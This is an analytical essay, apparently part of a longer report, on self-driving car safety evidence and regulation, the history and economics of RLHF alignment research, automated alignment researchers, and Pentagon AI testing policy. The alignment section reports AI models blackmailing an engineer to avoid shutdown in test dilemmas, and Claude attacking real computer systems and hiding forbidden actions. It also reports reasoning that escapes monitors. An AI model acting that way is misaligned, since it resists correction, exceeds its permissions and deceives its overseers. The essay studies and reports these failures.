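For *How Can We Know a Self-Driving Car Is Safe?* (2021), Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, interviewed 50 people who develop or research self-driving cars. Some treated safety as a matter of performance and offered statistics to reassure the public. Others thought that a developer also had to explain why the car behaved as it did and how anyone could test it. Stilgoe argued that asking whether a car is "safe enough" also means asking for what purpose and for whom. An average can't be used to answer either question, because it combines one person's losses with another's gains.

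Koopman's imagined country, where the cars kill fewer people but every victim is a child, illustrates the same point. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he describes a real dispute of this kind in Austin. He reports that when a television station asked about another school-bus violation, Waymo answered that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than human drivers did. That figure covers adults and children on every kind of street, but the school district wanted to know about children getting on and off buses. Crash statistics also leave out cars that pass a bus's stop sign without hitting anyone.

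Waymo's strongest reply is its breakdown by crash type. If its cars had moved danger from passengers to people outside, crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists should show the smallest safety gains, but they show larger gains than most other types. Waymo's cars had only seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so a large hidden shift of risk onto children or any other group on foot is unlikely. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, also said that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, which makes his claim about human drivers believable, but establishing it would require comparing the share of stopped school buses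 that Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass.

These replies work better for common injuries than for rare ones. In any one city, a child rarely steps out from behind a school bus into the path of a car, so a company's cars could drive hundreds of millions of miles before the danger affected its crash rate. Violations give an earlier warning, which is a reason to study them separately even when the average crash rate is very low.

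A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 raised a related question about what a self-driving car's driving should be compared with. A Waymo hit a child near an elementary school during drop-off hours, causing minor injuries. Waymo argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously so close to a school, which a comparison of braking alone would not settle.

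Crash rates also omit harm that involves no crash. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut brought public scrutiny of robotaxis in the city. Waymo's figures include a crash if a stalled robotaxi is hit from behind, but they don't include the delay to passengers on a bus stuck behind it.

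### Proof and permission

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, no one can use a vehicle as self-driving until the government has authorised it, which requires proof that it can drive safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is more demanding than Waymo's benchmark. Legality is a separate requirement, so a car that often broke traffic rules could fail even if it never hit anyone. The Act also makes it a crime for the company responsible to withhold safety information or give false information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. The government planned to bring the system fully into force in the second half of 2027, so it is not yet clear how much evidence officials will require.

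In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA looks for defects once the cars are on the road. Those standards still include little about how a car should drive. In April 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a framework meant to keep self-driving cars already on the road safe, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. Its first measures simplified crash reporting and opened an exemption programme to American-built vehicles that don't meet every existing standard.

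The department has since worked on both loosening and tightening the rules. In 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was also drafting requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, in response to their mishaps. Removing a pedal that nobody will press carries little risk. Rules on behaviour would matter more, because they would give NHTSA a standard to test cars against before a violation occurs.

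The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would go further and require a safety case. According to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a manufacturer would have to prepare one for each version of its driving system before selling or importing it, and the transportation secretary would have to issue the detailed rule by 30 September 2027. The kind of argument that UL 4600 describes, now voluntary, would become a legal duty. How far this would restrain a developer depends on whether anyone outside the company can examine and reject the safety case.

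The bill would also override state laws on self-driving cars and allow vehicles without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A state agency took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023. A final law could require better proof of safety and still make a dangerous service harder to stop, unless it let states keep that power or allowed NHTSA to act as quickly.

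A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against the draft, though she still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually. By June the bill had moved no further, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Another House committee had meanwhile voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would create a federal framework for self-driving trucks and other commercial vehicles, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether Congress would agree on wider rules.

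## Alignment research that made language models usable, 2017–2026

Companies could sell the first large language models without a regulator's permission, so they avoided the approval trap that held up self-driving cars. But the models often ignored what people asked them to do. The remedy came from alignment research, which tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The remedy improved the product so much that safety researchers have argued ever since about whether they should have developed it.

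### Training on people's comparisons

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. This training doesn't teach it to answer questions. If someone types "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?", the model may continue with more questions about laundry, because web pages often list them together.

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train a model. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and on models that summarise text from 2019. At the AI company OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to instructions of almost any kind. They worked in three steps:

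1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, the requests that users type. The model learns to imitate these answers.
2. The model writes several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

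The reward model is there because people could never read and judge all the answers that the third step produces. If it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person chose A is 73%. If the person chose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

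In the third step, the algorithm doesn't simply maximise the score. It subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from the one that the first step produced:

r − β ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to an answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the reward model wrongly favours answers that begin by praising the question, scoring one of them 3 and a plain answer 2. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the old one to write the flattering answer, and β is 0.3, the penalty is about 1.4. This lowers the flattering answer's score to about 1.6, so the plain answer scores higher if its own probability has not changed.

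The penalty limits the damage from the reward model's mistakes but doesn't correct them, and some of those mistakes come from the people who ranked the answers. Someone who can't check a chemistry answer may prefer a confident wrong one to a hesitant right one, and the model will then learn to sound confident.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues compared their models, called InstructGPT, with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried early versions of the models on OpenAI's website, and the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

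The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred an InstructGPT model the same size as GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when the researchers added text to GPT-3's prompts to help it follow instructions. Some of the gain therefore came from drawing out abilities that GPT-3 already had.

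InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that called for using only the supplied text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% less toxic text when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased. Contractors who had not helped to train it preferred it at about the same rate as those who had. This makes the preference result more convincing, although Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model mostly with the preferences of their contractors and themselves.

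They also measured what they called an alignment tax, the performance or money that a developer gives up for alignment. After RLHF, the model did worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. The team removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original next-word training into the third step.

Companies prefer safety methods with a low alignment tax because their competitors may not use those methods at all. If a method makes a model refuse dangerous requests but also makes it worse at writing software, the company may lose customers who write software, and it then has to accept the loss or hope that a regulator imposes the same method on everyone. InstructGPT's tax was arguably negative for the customers in the study, since they could get answers that people preferred to GPT-3's from a model less than a hundredth the size and much cheaper to run.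 Companies therefore did not have to be forced to adopt this kind of safety method.

OpenAI's researchers themselves linked their work to commercial use, writing that preventing unintended behaviour was especially important for models "deployed and used in hundreds of applications". But they also warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse, and they listed uses, including medical diagnosis, credit decisions and law enforcement, where companies should deploy language models "only with great care, or not at all". Their paper made language models much easier to sell and also argued for keeping them out of some markets, though its experiments supported only the commercial case.

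### Did it make AI safer?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and said they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Critics in the safety field argued that alignment researchers had given the AI industry the product it lacked and started a race between Google and Microsoft.

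Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF and led OpenAI's work on applying it to language models, answered critics of RLHF early in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had never thought of RLHF as a complete solution, and expected it to fail when people could no longer judge a model's actions, or when a model behaved well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. But most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on costly human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what would go wrong with it later. He wanted to get the basic version working so that others could study its failures and build better methods on top of it.

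He also thought the method had brought powerful AI only slightly closer, because companies would have adopted it anyway once it was worth money, and imitating good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild guess" was that his work between 2017 and 2020 had shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days.

One critic in the replies guessed instead that ChatGPT alone had attracted about $10 billion in extra AI investment, and credited RLHF with most of its success. Christiano replied that other things mattered much more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and made it easy for the public to try, and people had not appreciated how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He accepted the $10 billion figure as plausible after the critic said that total AI investment in 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion. But he thought that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed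 human-level AI by only 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic thought that the extra investment had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks.

Neither could test these numbers. The closest thing to an experiment was a pair of OpenAI models from 2022, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement from the reward model, though the two models may have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for its hostility to users. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as some outsiders suspected, then RLHF determined whether a company could sell its chatbot. Others thought the hostility came from poor training data.

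In another reply, a critic said that if, as claimed, companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. This is true, but an earlier start also brings forward the commercial effects, so the work was worthwhile only if safety researchers gained more from the extra time than the companies did. Christiano also warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to justify each project by the important failure it would help to fix.

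He also argued that withholding the method would have postponed the problem and made it worse. People would have underestimated what language models could do until someone made one usable, and then companies would have rushed to catch up. A critic replied that it would be better if everyone decided not to rush at that point. That would be better, but someone would need the power to hold the companies back, and in 2023 no one clearly had that power.

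### Failure rate times use

The dispute was partly about how failure rates and usage combine to determine harm. If each failure does the same damage, total harm is proportional to the failure rate times the amount of use. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 1,000, or 1,000 times a month. Researchers then halve the failure rate, and the safer chatbot attracts three times as much use. It now gives dangerous advice in one of every 2,000 conversations, but with three million conversations a month that makes 1,500 dangerous answers, which do 50% more harm than before.

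If research cuts the failure rate by a fraction c, total harm rises only if use grows by more than a factor of 1/(1 − c). If the rate is halved, total harm stays the same when use doubles. A 90% cut allows use to grow tenfold before total harm rises, and a 99% cut allows it to grow a hundredfold. The earlier break-even point for Waymo's robotaxis follows from the same rule.

This account is incomplete because it leaves out the benefit people get from using the chatbot. If each conversation is worth one unit to the user, the net benefit is the number of conversations minus the harm from the failures, measured in the same units.

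| Cost of one failure | Net benefit before the research | Net benefit after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 units | +800,000 | +2,700,000 |
| 1,500 units | −500,000 | +750,000 |
| 5,000 units | −4,000,000 | −4,500,000 |

The research added 500 failures and two million useful conversations, so it does net harm only if a failure does more than 4,000 times as much harm as a useful conversation does good. Users who knew about that much harm and suffered it themselves would stop using the chatbot. The argument that safer products do more harm is therefore strongest when the victims are other people or the users don't know about the danger. It is weaker if the extra users would otherwise have relied on something worse, such as a less careful chatbot.

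Some harms can happen only once, such as losing control of an AI system for good. For these harms, whether anyone releases the system matters more than how often people use it. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe if released, and its developer is worried enough that the chance of release is only 20%. The total risk is 2%. If research then halves the danger to 5%, and the reassured developer becomes 80% likely to release the system, the total risk doubles to 4%. It would have stayed at 2% if the chance of release had risen only to 40%. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would also end all later benefits, so counting useful conversations can't settle whether the release was wise.

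If the developer was going to release the system regardless, the same research cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, and nobody should regret it. Christiano's case therefore depends heavily on his claim that companies would have built these products anyway. The same reasoning supports setting the acceptable level of risk before the research results are known, as some AI companies have since tried to do with release thresholds.

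Wider use increases harm more when research fixes only the failures that users can see. If visible failures halve and use triples as a result, a hidden fault that the research didn't address does three times as much damage.

### Paying for safety

Whether companies also fix the hidden faults depends partly on what customers will pay for. The customers in the InstructGPT study wanted a model that did as they asked and didn't invent facts. This demand funds a good deal of alignment work, because an unreliable assistant is also a bad product, but it is no reason to expect customers to pay for protection against a danger that has never affected them.

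*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, allows that businesses might prefer safer developers because they fear data leaks, but doubts that this would do much about catastrophic risks. (P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Investors might favour safer developers too, since a public safety failure could drive other investors away, but the post argues that if they did, they would be funding more safety research and pushing for stricter rules. It also cites the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a case where a developer lost business because of its caution.

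The post concludes that safety research can backfire, because it assumes that safeguards slow a company down. Without regulation, only cautious companies adopt them, so the reckless ones pull ahead and come to lead the industry. Christiano's critics had the opposite concern, that alignment would speed up the companies that adopted it. Both effects are possible, depending on the kind of work. RLHF made a product more attractive, so even a reckless company would want it, whereas months of extra testing before release bring in no new customers. Regulation would therefore do more to spread the testing than to spread methods like RLHF.

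### Training that carries over

By 2025 companies were selling language models as agents, which use software and carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some, including its own Claude, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its training. Claude's alignment training had been enough for a chatbot, but nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools.

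As a remedy, the researchers trained Claude on thousands of invented dilemmas like those in the test. They tried several versions of this training and measured how often the model chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| Examples where the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
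| Nearly three times as many of those examples | About 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging. Those training conversations look very different from the test, because a person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. They contain less than a twentieth as much text as the training in the row above, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on cases like the test raised the test score but did not improve results on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues considered such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

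The researchers also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic sets out for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They did not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating, and they could not rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they had not tested.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which most of the direct training was narrow and a few carefully made sets were not. The models had also become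 more capable. Lindsey reported that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read.

### Ten failures with a benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do some of this alignment research. They picked ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), invented facts, privacy violations and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, using about half an hour of computing per attempt. They saw their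 scores on several benchmarks (standard tests) but not the questions, and the human researchers kept another benchmark secret.

The best methods reduced all ten failures and generally also worked on the secret benchmarks, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was the best of about 150. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, so laboratories may use agents in much the same way, trying many methods and keeping the best.

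Anthropic says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the detailed results suggest an alignment tax. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the check could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ten drops together are harder to dismiss, because if the training had no real effect, and rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,024 trials. The cases were not fully independent, since some used the same model and all used the same questions, but a company that wanted to sell these models would be unwise to assume that the fixes did no harm.

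Chen and colleagues chose failures that were widely studied and plausible in a deployed model, and they needed public benchmarks to measure success. They therefore limited their conclusion to "well-characterized failures". An agent of this kind improves a score, so it has nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark. The researchers said their method might miss failures that are new, rare, or visible only after days of work.

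Rare failures are a particular problem for a product with many users. The benchmarks in the study averaged about 200 questions each. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 0.2% chance of appearing in 200, yet it would happen 10,000 times in a billion. A company could fix every problem its benchmarks test for, win customers as a result, and then cause more of the harm they don't test for because more people use its product.

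Other recent work also favours problems where researchers can measure results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to a type of disguised harmful request, all of which the researchers could score automatically. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards practical problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey's team made a similar move towards work that could help within 18 months.

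Money is one explanation for the move towards practical work. Another is that researchers in any field prefer problems where they can tell whether they have succeeded, and Christiano had argued for solving real, visible problems one at a time. The move also led Lindsey's team to study misbehaviour that a model plans without writing it down, which users rarely notice. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. If he is right, researchers may learn little about the failures that matter most from the ones they can measure today.

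Someone still has to decide what to measure, and automation could give researchers more time to do it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that alignment had far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If agents can handle the failures that already have benchmarks, researchers could look for new failures and build tests for them. Companies could equally use the agents to raise the scores that customers already look at.

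## The Pentagon from responsible AI to removing test barriers, 2020–2026

Commercial customers influence which language model failures a company fixes. The US Department of Defense buys the same models but also decides how much testing it wants before its own people use them. In 2020 it made testing a condition of using AI. By January 2026 its leaders thought delay was the greater danger and listed testing among the obstacles to remove.

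### Trust as a route to faster use

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted five ethical principles requiring the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. People can switch off a governable system if it behaves in unintended ways. A drone that had passed its tests over desert would therefore need new tests before it flew over a city, and its operators would need a way to deactivate it in either place.

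In June 2022, the department turned these principles into a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Officials named trust as its goal because they thought commanders would not use AI they distrusted and the public would not support it. The Defense Science Board had also presented trust as an aid to adoption since 2012. To earn that trust, officials planned a common framework for testing, monitoring of systems in use, measures of confidence in an algorithm's answers, and feedback from users.

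The department incorporated this work into Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The Department of War, as the administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, says the directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the principles and the strategy.

This kind of argument protects testing only while leaders believe that distrust is slowing them down. If they decide that the trust gained from testing isn't worth the time it takes, their wish for speed becomes a reason to cut the tests.

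### The January 2026 memo

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made that decision in the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told his staff to treat disputes over risk as if the country were at war. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", he ordered them to eliminate blockers in areas including data sharing, security approvals for software, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification".

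Hegseth may have been objecting only to needless testing, since he was attacking rules that inhibit "rapid experimentation and fielding", but he did not say how to tell a needless test from a useful one. He left that to a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the official in charge of research and engineering and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive the operational testing that Congress has written into law. It might be able to waive the senior review of autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which began as department policy, although Hegseth did not mention the directive.

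The strategy also changed what officials have to measure. Seven "pace-setting projects", including one on swarms and one on AI agents for battle management, must report each month on how fast they deploy and how quickly they complete a cycle of operations. Future funding will depend largely on other measures, which cover how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Hegseth asked for no separate measure of reliability or accidents. Mission impact would capture some failures, but a system that works on 99 missions and attacks the wrong building on the hundredth could still score well.

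Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. A test team that needs two months to examine a model would finish a month after people started using it. Frequent updates can repair faults sooner, and his plan for continuous field experiments, with feedback in days, is a form of testing. This testing suits software that drafts supply orders, because someone can correct a bad order, but a bad decision about a target may be impossible to correct.

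### Is delay the greater danger?

In the strategy's most quoted sentence, Hegseth tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. If he meant it as AI researchers do, he was accepting that some systems would misbehave. But in a management document the word could also mean agreement between offices, so he may have been accepting objections from some of them instead.

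The claim may well be true of some systems. In a hypothetical case, a new defence against small drones would save four soldiers a month at a base. A full test would take three months, so waiting for it would mean 12 more deaths. But the software may have a fault that would kill 60 people before anyone noticed. If it does, the full test would have an 80% chance of finding the fault, and engineers could fix it at once. A two-week test would have a 50% chance of finding it, and waiting for that test would mean two more deaths.

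| Chance that the fault exists | Lives saved by the full test, minus lives lost to delay | Lives saved by the short test, minus lives lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −11.0 | −1.4 |
| 10% | −7.2 | +1.0 |
| 40% | +7.2 | +10.0 |
| 80% | +26.4 | +22.0 |

If the fault is very unlikely, Hegseth is right and the base should have the weapon today. If the chance of a fault is 10%, a short test is best, and the full test is better than the short one only when the fault is more likely than not. So no single ranking of delay against misbehaviour can be correct for every system, because the answer also depends on the chance of a fault, which testers try to find out. A board that waives the test has to guess that chance, and the people asking for the waiver usually make the most optimistic guess.

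### The testing office

Hegseth had already cut the department's independent testers. Congress created their office, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals over weapons including the M16 rifle. The armed services run their own tests, but the office oversees them for major programmes and reports to both the secretary and Congress. This gives people outside a weapons programme the evidence to object to it.

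The order, published as the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), reduced the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended contractor support within seven days. Press reports and official documents give different figures for the office's earlier staff size, mainly because they count different things.

| What the source counts | Before | Ordered | Cut |
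|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian and military staff together | 94 | 45 | 52% |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the first two totals. The last comes from the department, which told reporters that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). That still leaves 24 civilians unexplained. The department may have left out the office's Army, Navy and Air Force civilians because the order sent them back to their services.

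The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report's breakdown by unit accounts for only 89 of the original 126 posts. The other 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One of these handled emerging technologies, so its loss is more relevant to AI than one would infer from the total.

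### What the auditors found

The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. By September 2025 it had recovered to 45 civilian posts, according to Military Times (2026). Each authorised post had covered about two programmes before the cuts and covered nearly four after the recovery. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in fields where they lacked expertise, such as electronic warfare, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

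Some of the 92 programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so a shorter list does not always mean weaker oversight. The office decided that it no longer needed to watch others, and GAO's published totals do not separate these from the rest.

The office's coverage was weakest for the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and weapons the services want soon. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Staff feared that the services could choose this route to avoid tests that the law requires elsewhere. The 2025 cuts can't explain the whole gap. Coverage already worried lawmakers in the 2024 fiscal year, when Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, and the law still doesn't name the fast track as part of the office's duties. The services may also have tested the other 95 or so programmes themselves.

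GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity and increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. It did not report a case where this had happened, which makes its evidence weaker, and some of that evidence came from staff who had lost colleagues and had reason to dislike the reorganisation. But an office with too few people to find faults will document fewer of them, so the lack of a confirmed case offers little reassurance.

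Outsiders can now check less of the Pentagon's weapons testing. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in a letter that the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress and the public had learned from those reports which weapons were failing their tests.

### The department's case

To justify the cuts, Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that cutting them would save over $300 million a year. The loss of 96 posts could account for only a small part of that sum, so most of the saving must come from contractors and other spending. According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, by May 2026 the department had still not given Congress an analysis to justify the reorganisation.

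His broader argument is more persuasive. In November 2025 he told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A flawed weapon in the field may protect soldiers better than an excellent one that arrives after the war. A commander who lacks the weapon also takes a risk, but test reports don't include it. The armed forces had sent untested robots to Iraq and Afghanistan for this reason.

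The old way of testing also had flaws. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's policies for its main acquisition routes largely lacked four good practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using detailed digital models, and collecting user feedback as the design develops. Faults found late hold up deployment and are expensive to fix, because engineers have already built other parts of the system around them. But finding them earlier requires testers at the start of many more projects, which is difficult with fewer testers.

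The cuts may have had another motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were at least partly a response to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. If the sources are right, Hegseth was protecting a favoured project from scrutiny as well as saving money, but readers don't know who they are or what interests they have.

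### Two meanings of assurance

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that put much more emphasis on assurance than Hegseth had. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption still comes first, and agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But under assurance, Trump required AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and he told agencies to prioritize research on all four properties.

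The definitions are close to those that safety researchers use. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when the conditions change. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is nearly a definition of alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. An AI that plans routes for supply trucks is reliable if it finds good routes on mapped roads, and robust if it still does so after a flood. It is steerable if its developers can make it value the drivers' safety above speed, and controllable if a dispatcher can see a bad route and cancel it.

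Trump also gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and he asked for plans for an AI test range. These orders could support research that delays a system or speeds it up. But he provided no money, and both the research and the range depend on what Congress appropriates.

In the same pillar, assurance also means protection against someone else stopping an AI system that is working as the government wants. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

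That fear is legitimate. A missile warning system would be of little use if its supplier could switch it off during a battle, whether on principle, over a payment dispute, or because hackers had taken over the supplier's computers. Any buyer of critical equipment would want protection against this.

The two kinds of assurance can still conflict. If the supplier of the missile warning software discovers that the software mistakes certain clouds for missiles, the supplier can warn the government but may not disable or substantially change the software without approval. The government then has to judge the warning and act in time. Moving the power to stop a system from the supplier to the government is safe only if the government has people who can recognise when to stop it, and Hegseth had reduced the staff of one office that employed such people.

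### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connected the June memorandum to a dispute earlier in the year. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. He wanted the law and the chain of command, not the company, to decide what the military did with a model.

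Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

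Anthropic was trying to make a release decision for two uses of a product it had already sold, which is a brake on deployment held by the developer. The department's objection was partly sound, because voters can't remove a company's executives and a military that depended on several suppliers might have to follow different rules for each. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a rule that bars every limit beyond the law treats a limit based on the model's weaknesses the same as one based on the company's politics.

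On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national security risk under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the ruling conflicts with a decision by a federal court in northern California on a parallel designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had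 reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the panel's ruling stood.

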